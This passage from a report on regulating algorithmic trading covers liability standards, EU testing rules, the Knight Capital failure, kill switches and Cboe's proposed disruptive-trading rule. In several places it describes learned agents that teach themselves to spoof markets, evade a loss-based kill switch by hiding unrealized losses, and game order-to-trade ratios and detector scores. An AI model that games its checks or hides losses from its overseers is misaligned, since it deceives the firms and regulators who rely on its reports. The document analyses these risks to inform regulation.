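One proposal is to hold firms liable for the effects of their agents' orders, regardless of what anyone knew. Firms would then have a reason to look for manipulation rather than avoid learning about it. This could also bring the penalty closer to the harm. A spoofer may earn far less than its victims lose, as in Byrd's simulation, so a penalty that only took away the firm's profit could leave most of the damage uncompensated.

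It is hard to prove how much an order moved prices in a real market, which can't be rerun with a different agent as Byrd's simulation could. After the flash crash, experts with detailed order data still disagreed about the effect of one man's orders. A court would face the same argument in any case where damages depended on price impact. Honest market makers also sometimes mislead other programs by changing their minds. If they had to pay damages every time, they would post fewer and smaller orders, and investors would pay wider spreads.

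Recklessness is a narrower standard. A firm would be liable if it knew of a serious risk that its agent would manipulate the market and used the agent anyway. The exchange group Cboe has turned to this standard in its rule-making. The standard becomes stricter as more research is published. Since Byrd's experiment in 2022 and the work of Cartea and colleagues, a firm that lets a profit-seeking agent place and cancel large orders can hardly call spoofing unforeseeable. Whether the firm foresaw a market crash is a separate question, and it could still say that it had not, as Aldrich and colleagues say of Sarao.

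A careful firm may still escape liability when its agent does harm. For example, a firm that relied on a detector like Byrd's would appear careful even if its agent had learned to mislead the market in ways the detector missed.

The third proposal, a duty to supervise and test, makes the failure to check an offence in itself. The regulator would not have to prove intent or measure price impact, only that the firm had skipped tests it should have run. Useful tests would include:

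- comparing how often the agent's large and small orders trade
- filling part of a large order to see whether the agent cancels the rest
- measuring the losses of simulated traders who rely on order-book imbalance, compared with their losses to an honest agent

This is the most practical of the three because it concerns things that people at the firm control. But firms may run the required tests, file the results and think no further. A simulator can also leave out the traders whom the agent would learn to mislead on a real exchange.

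The duty would work better alongside a limited form of liability for effects. A firm could be required to give up its profits from misleading orders even if it had tested properly, while fines and criminal charges would depend on recklessness or intent. This would leave some losses uncompensated, but no firm could keep money its agent made by spoofing, and regulators would not have to treat an honest failure as a crime.

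Firms would have to keep more records for a learning agent than for an ordinary trading program. An audit trail shows which orders the agent placed, but not how it would have reacted if one of them had traded. To find that out, investigators need the version of the policy that was running at the time, and an agent that learns while it trades may have replaced that version within minutes.

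## How exchanges and regulators constrain trading algorithms

Firms in Europe must test their trading algorithms. Once an algorithm has passed its tests, it is subject to limits on each order, caps on messages, trading halts and kill switches, and its owner may face discipline afterwards. These controls apply to particular traders or stop trading when something goes wrong, whereas speed bumps and batch auctions change how a market handles everyone's orders. Regulators designed most of the controls to catch malfunctions, which tend to produce absurd orders or lose the owner money. An exploit often does neither, so it can get past these controls.

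### Testing before release

The EU's main law on trading, MiFID II, covers any trading in which a computer decides some detail of an order other than where to send it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). Article 17 requires firms to prevent their systems from sending erroneous orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Firms must also make sure nobody can use the systems for market abuse or to break an exchange's rules.

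Under a technical standard called RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working under stress. Before releasing it, the firm must set limits on how many products the algorithm trades, how many orders it sends and how large a position it builds. Once a year the firm must assess its own compliance, which includes testing its systems with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months.

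These tests are good at finding malfunctions but less useful against an exploit that the firm wants. Athena's Gravy program did what its owners designed it to do, so a test for unintended behaviour would have found nothing wrong with it.

Unintended behaviour is harder to define for a learned agent than for an ordinary program. Engineers can compare an ordinary program with its design, but if they trained an agent only to make a profit, any profitable behaviour arguably fits the design. A test for unintended behaviour means little unless somebody first writes down what the agent must not do.

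On 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing for the national regulators that supervise algorithmic trading, because they had been applying the rules differently (ESMA, 2026). According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why.

ESMA's supervisory briefing treats strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that this includes models that don't send orders themselves but influence the orders another program sends. A firm therefore can't avoid the testing duties by having a separate program send the orders.

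Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that ESMA also wants firms to watch for small changes that add up to a large, untested one. For example, a firm might retest its agent only if an update changes the agent's action in more than 1 percent of a fixed set of test situations. If the agent retrains every night and changes its action in a different 0.5 percent of the situations each time, the firm never retests it, even though the agent's action has changed in every situation after 200 nights. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it fully tested, it would retest the agent on the third night.

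Under the briefing, compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the trading systems work, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This is a low standard, because "It predicts the next price movement from the order book and chooses the most profitable order" is a fair description of both an honest market maker and Byrd's spoofing agent.

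Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, published a review of how firms that trade with their own money complied with it. The regulator criticised some firms for keeping poor records of testing and for having compliance teams that lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who build the algorithms.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

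Knight Capital, the American broker whose software failed on 1 August 2012, shows what can happen when a mistake gets past testing. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. A program called SMARS received customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how it failed:

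1. SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter told Power Peg to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
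4. A technician copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.
5. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

Knight's SMARS system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares. It lost more than $460 million.

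From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

### Limits checked before each order

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. The rule applies to the broker's own trading and to customers who trade through its connection. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them.

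Knight had some controls of this kind, but most checked orders before they reached SMARS, the system that failed. One limit kept prices within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that had arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The limit might not have helped anyway, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares and most trades looked normal individually.

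An enforced limit on the total position would have contained the loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders once the account exceeded it. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million in less than a second. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first penalty under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's incentive to be careful. That incentive came mainly from the loss, which a firm that profits from an exploit doesn't face.

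RTS 6 requires similar limits on the price, value and size of each order. It also requires a throttle that shuts a strategy down after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a person switches it back on. A throttle on Power Peg would have stopped Knight's losses early. Dillon Eustace's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) notes that the ESMA briefing also discusses the difference between hard blocks, which reject an order outright, and soft blocks, which a trader can override.

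Limits on the size of a single order do little against spoofing. In the earlier example, the spoofer placed a false order for 3,000 shares. If orders were capped at 100 shares, the spoofer could create the same imbalance with thirty orders. A cap on the total a trader may have waiting at one price would be harder to avoid, but it would also restrict market makers who really want to buy that many shares.

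Price limits can stop exploits that depend on an absurd price, provided the reference price is reliable. A limit based on prices at other exchanges would have blocked the sales of ether at 250 times the usual price in the Quoine case. A limit based on Quoine's own order book might not have, because the reasonably priced offers had gone. Snipers and people who trade with themselves for rebates use ordinary prices and sizes, so limits like these don't affect them.

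### Message caps

A cap on messages protects an exchange from floods of orders, whether they come from a fault or from a trader trying to slow rivals down. It can also make exploits that need enormous numbers of messages impractical. Eurex's packet limit does this, if Mosaic is right about how its rivals traded.

Some exchanges look at orders in relation to trades instead. A common measure is

(number of orders / number of trades) − 1,

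and there is a second version that uses the number of shares. It seems a natural way to catch traders who place orders they don't mean to fill, but it can get spoofers and market makers the wrong way round.

A limit of 20 on the order-to-trade ratio would penalize the honest market maker in the previous section but not the trader in the spoofing example. The market maker placed 1,000 orders for 10 shares each, of which 20 traded, so its ratio was 49 whether measured in orders or in shares. The spoofer placed two orders, one of which traded, so its ratio was 1 in orders and 3,200/200 − 1, or 15, in shares.

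The market maker could meet the limit cheaply by making 29 extra purchases of one share each, which would bring the first ratio down to 20. With the two-cent spread in the earlier order book, each purchase costs one cent more than the share is worth, so the total cost is 29 cents plus fees. To meet the limit based on shares, it would have to buy 290 shares, for €2.90 more than they are worth. Neither set of purchases would make the market maker any more willing to trade at the prices it quotes. An agent whose reward included a penalty for exceeding the ratio could easily learn to do the same.

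Charging for each message doesn't reliably prevent spoofing. Byrd's agent paid a small fee for every message and still learned to spoof, because each false order earned far more than it cost.

### Trading halts

If an algorithm gets past the controls on its orders, the exchange may still stop trading when the price moves too far. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to recover. Halts are meant to give buyers time to return, and this one did, but one episode can't show that the pause caused the recovery.

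Since the flash crash, American exchanges have adopted price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, trades can't take place more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in the crash. Under this rule, they could not have dropped immediately below about $38.

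Because the band follows the price, it restricts sudden moves much more than gradual ones. When a price climbs steadily, the five-minute average is roughly what the price was two and a half minutes earlier. A share that rises 1 percent a minute is therefore only about 2.5 percent above its average and stays within the band. After 45 minutes, it could be up more than 50 percent. A patient manipulator could move a price a long way without causing a halt, if other traders didn't push it back.

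Most of the manipulation described earlier involved far smaller moves. In the example based on Athena's trading, the closing price rose by four cents on a $20 share, or 0.2 percent. A price band narrow enough to catch that move would halt trading repeatedly throughout the day. Knight's trading moved prices more than Athena's did, but the SEC linked it to moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

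### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill switch, which cancels all of an algorithm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. Knight had no procedure for shutting SMARS down, and its technicians tried to repair the system while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

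Staff also struggled to find the source of the problem. Senior staff saw the position growing as soon as the market opened, but the account combined shares from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

A kill switch stops a firm's orders but doesn't remove the shares it already holds. If a market maker has bought shares in one market and is about to sell futures against them in another, using the switch can block the sale and leave the firm exposed to a fall in price. Firms therefore have a reason to hesitate before using the switch, even when a minute's delay could cost them millions.

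Firms usually set automatic kill switches to trigger on losses or excessive activity, and successful exploits typically involve neither. A spoofing agent that earns a steady profit looks better on the firm's monitors than a legitimate agent that is temporarily losing money, so the exchange or regulator would have to detect and stop it.

An agent might also learn to evade the switch. If the switch counts losses only when the agent sells, and training episodes end when the switch is triggered, the agent can prolong an episode by never selling at a loss. Its reported results would look safe while its unrealized losses grew. Valuing the whole position at current prices would count those losses, but the agent could then gain by moving the prices, as the agent with the mid-price reward did.

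### Cboe's list of banned practices

When these controls fail to stop an exploit, the exchange can punish those responsible afterwards. Discipline works better if exchanges specify in their rules what they forbid. American exchanges have long relied on a requirement that members follow "just and equitable principles of trade", and have issued circulars explaining how they interpret it. In January 2026 the options exchange Cboe tried to put its interpretation into a rule.

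The proposed Rule 8.23, set out in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), required traders to submit every order for the purpose of a genuine trade or in good faith for some other legitimate purpose. It then listed eleven practices that fail this test:

| | Practice | State of mind mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placing an order to cancel it, or change it, before it can trade | Intent when placing it |
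| 2 | Sending messages that mislead other traders | Intent |
| 3 | Making trades under an agreement to reverse them, without a real economic purpose or without market risk | None, but there must be an agreement |
| 4 | Using orders to signal that another order is coming, or to coordinate with another trader | Purpose |
| 5 | Using immediate-or-cancel orders except to trade with waiting orders, or using them excessively | Purpose, but none for excessive use |
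| 6 | Overloading or delaying systems, for example by splitting one order into several messages | Intent |
| 7 | Sending messages that could disrupt systems | Intent or recklessness |
| 8 | Disrupting orderly trading or fair execution | Intent or recklessness |
| 9 | Repeatedly sending messages the exchange can't act on, to gain speed | Purpose |
| 10 | Sending incomplete, corrupted or malformed data | Intent |
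| 11 | Repeatedly preventing messages from reaching the exchange and being processed | None |

An immediate-or-cancel order trades at once or not at all. The last three practices cover the techniques in the Eurex dispute. Taken literally, the eleventh would even forbid firms from using a discard range like the one Eurex provides.

Cboe also listed conduct that would not normally break the rule, including cancelling a genuine order because the market had changed and offering to buy a different number of shares than the trader offered to sell. These exceptions protected honest market makers, whose orders can look like spoofing. A learned spoofer's orders would fit the same description, but the exceptions applied only "absent other factors or circumstances", so Cboe could investigate further.

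A trader might try to get round the spoofing ban by letting a few large orders trade so that all of them look genuine. To address this, the draft would make a full or partial trade only one factor for Cboe to consider.

### What traders objected to

Two industry groups, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association and the Principal Traders Group, complained that parts of Cboe's proposed rule on disruptive trading were too vague, and asked how many immediate-or-cancel orders would be "excessive". According to Katten's *Cboe Defends Proposed Disruptive Trading Rule in Response to Industry Pushback*, Cboe declined to give a number and said it would look at the circumstances, so that it wouldn't punish genuine orders when markets were volatile.

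The reply makes sense as a defence against gaming, since a trader who knows the limit is 10,000 can send 9,999. But it leaves honest traders unsure what is allowed. Cboe had earlier told them not to send these orders in anticipation of an order that might arrive, but in its reply it said they could try to trade with an order that had not yet reached the book. If Cboe's interpretation can change like this, traders have some reason to want it in writing.

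The objection about recklessness is more important for learned agents. Under similar rules at futures exchanges, an exchange can find intent if a trader more likely than not meant to cause a prohibited disruption. Cboe's version added "or was reckless". Katten pointed out that this could let Cboe punish a trader for spoofing, which the rule defines by intent, after proving only recklessness.

Cboe defended the wording by saying that recklessness was a higher standard than the futures exchanges' test. The law firm Katten rightly found this hard to understand. Someone who ignores an obvious risk is reckless even if they don't want the harm, so recklessness is normally easier to prove.

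The recklessness standard could decide the case against a firm whose agent learns to spoof without being told to, because recklessness may be all that Cboe could prove. The industry groups argued that Cboe may not have the legal power to set this standard. It also seems odd to treat recklessness as a way of proving intent. A separate offence of recklessly running an agent that spoofs would cover the same firms without changing what "intent" means.

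Cboe offered to consider some changes, including expressly requiring intent for messages it can't act on. But it refused to allow messages that a trader sends only to reduce delay. Some firms use these messages to keep a connection ready.

### Suspension and an unclear outcome

Cboe had filed the rule under a procedure for uncontroversial changes, which take effect without the SEC's approval. The exchange argued that it was only writing down what its rules already prohibited. The SEC had 60 days to suspend the rule and did so on the 59th, 20 March. The SEC's *Suspension of and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) reached no conclusion on whether the rule would protect investors or burden competition unnecessarily, and said the agency wanted more time to consider both questions.

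In July the SEC gave itself until 30 September to decide on the proposal (*Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action on Proceedings*, 2026). The outcome is unclear. On 25 November, Cboe's published list of rule filings did not show the proposal as either pending or in effect. Cboe may have withdrawn it, as the list also omits a fee proposal that Cboe withdrew in May, according to the SEC. Or the SEC may have rejected the proposal.

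Cboe says its existing rules forbid nearly everything on the list, so it could still discipline traders for the same conduct. Traders would have less warning of where the limits are than if the proposed rule had passed.

### Numbers, lists and general standards

Exchanges can use three broad kinds of rules against exploits: numerical limits, lists of forbidden acts, and general standards such as good faith. An optimizer can get around each kind in a different way.

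A numerical limit is the easiest kind of rule to satisfy while defeating its purpose, because a trader can measure exactly how close it is to the limit. The cap on order size failed against the spoofer because the spoofer could split its order. Splitting doesn't help against a cap on a firm's total position, since a thousand small purchases add up to the same position as one large one. Limits work best when they measure something close to the harm they are meant to prevent. The size of Knight's unwanted position was very close to the harm, but a spoofer does harm by giving other traders false beliefs, which no exchange can count.

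Lists of banned practices leave less room for argument about the acts they name, but an optimizer can look for an act that isn't on them. For example, a firm might start sending an order before the news arrives and then find it doesn't want to trade. If the exchange bans corrupting the message, the firm can complete it as a valid immediate-or-cancel order at a price nobody will accept. The message is complete and reaches the exchange, so the ban on malformed data doesn't apply. The fifth practice on Cboe's list would cover this order because it isn't meant to trade. The firm could then switch to an ordinary limit order and cancel it a moment later, which the first practice covers.

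Each of these bans depends more on the trader's purpose than the one before. The exchange can check whether a message is malformed, but to enforce the ban on the first practice, it has to show why somebody placed the order. A list of bans that keeps up with inventive traders therefore relies on the same judgement as a general standard.

A standard such as good faith is the hardest of the three to game because it has no literal wording that a trader can satisfy while violating its intent. But it also leaves traders, including honest ones, unsure what will be punished. Suppose an exploit earns €1 million and the exchange punishes one case in ten. The fine has to exceed €10 million to make the exploit unprofitable on average. If the exchange would also wrongly punish one honest trader in a hundred, a €10 million fine would cost honest traders an average of €100,000 each, so an honest strategy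 that earns less than that wouldn't be worth running.

A general standard such as "good faith" is also hard to use with a learning agent, because engineers have to turn it into a number the agent can be trained on, such as a spoofing detector's score. That number has the same weakness as other numerical limits. The standard still applies to the firm, whose staff can review what the agent does and decide whether to leave it running.

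Eurex now limits how many packets a firm may send and bans firms from bypassing the count. The limit works automatically and lets honest firms know how much they may send, while the ban discourages people from looking for new ways to avoid being counted.
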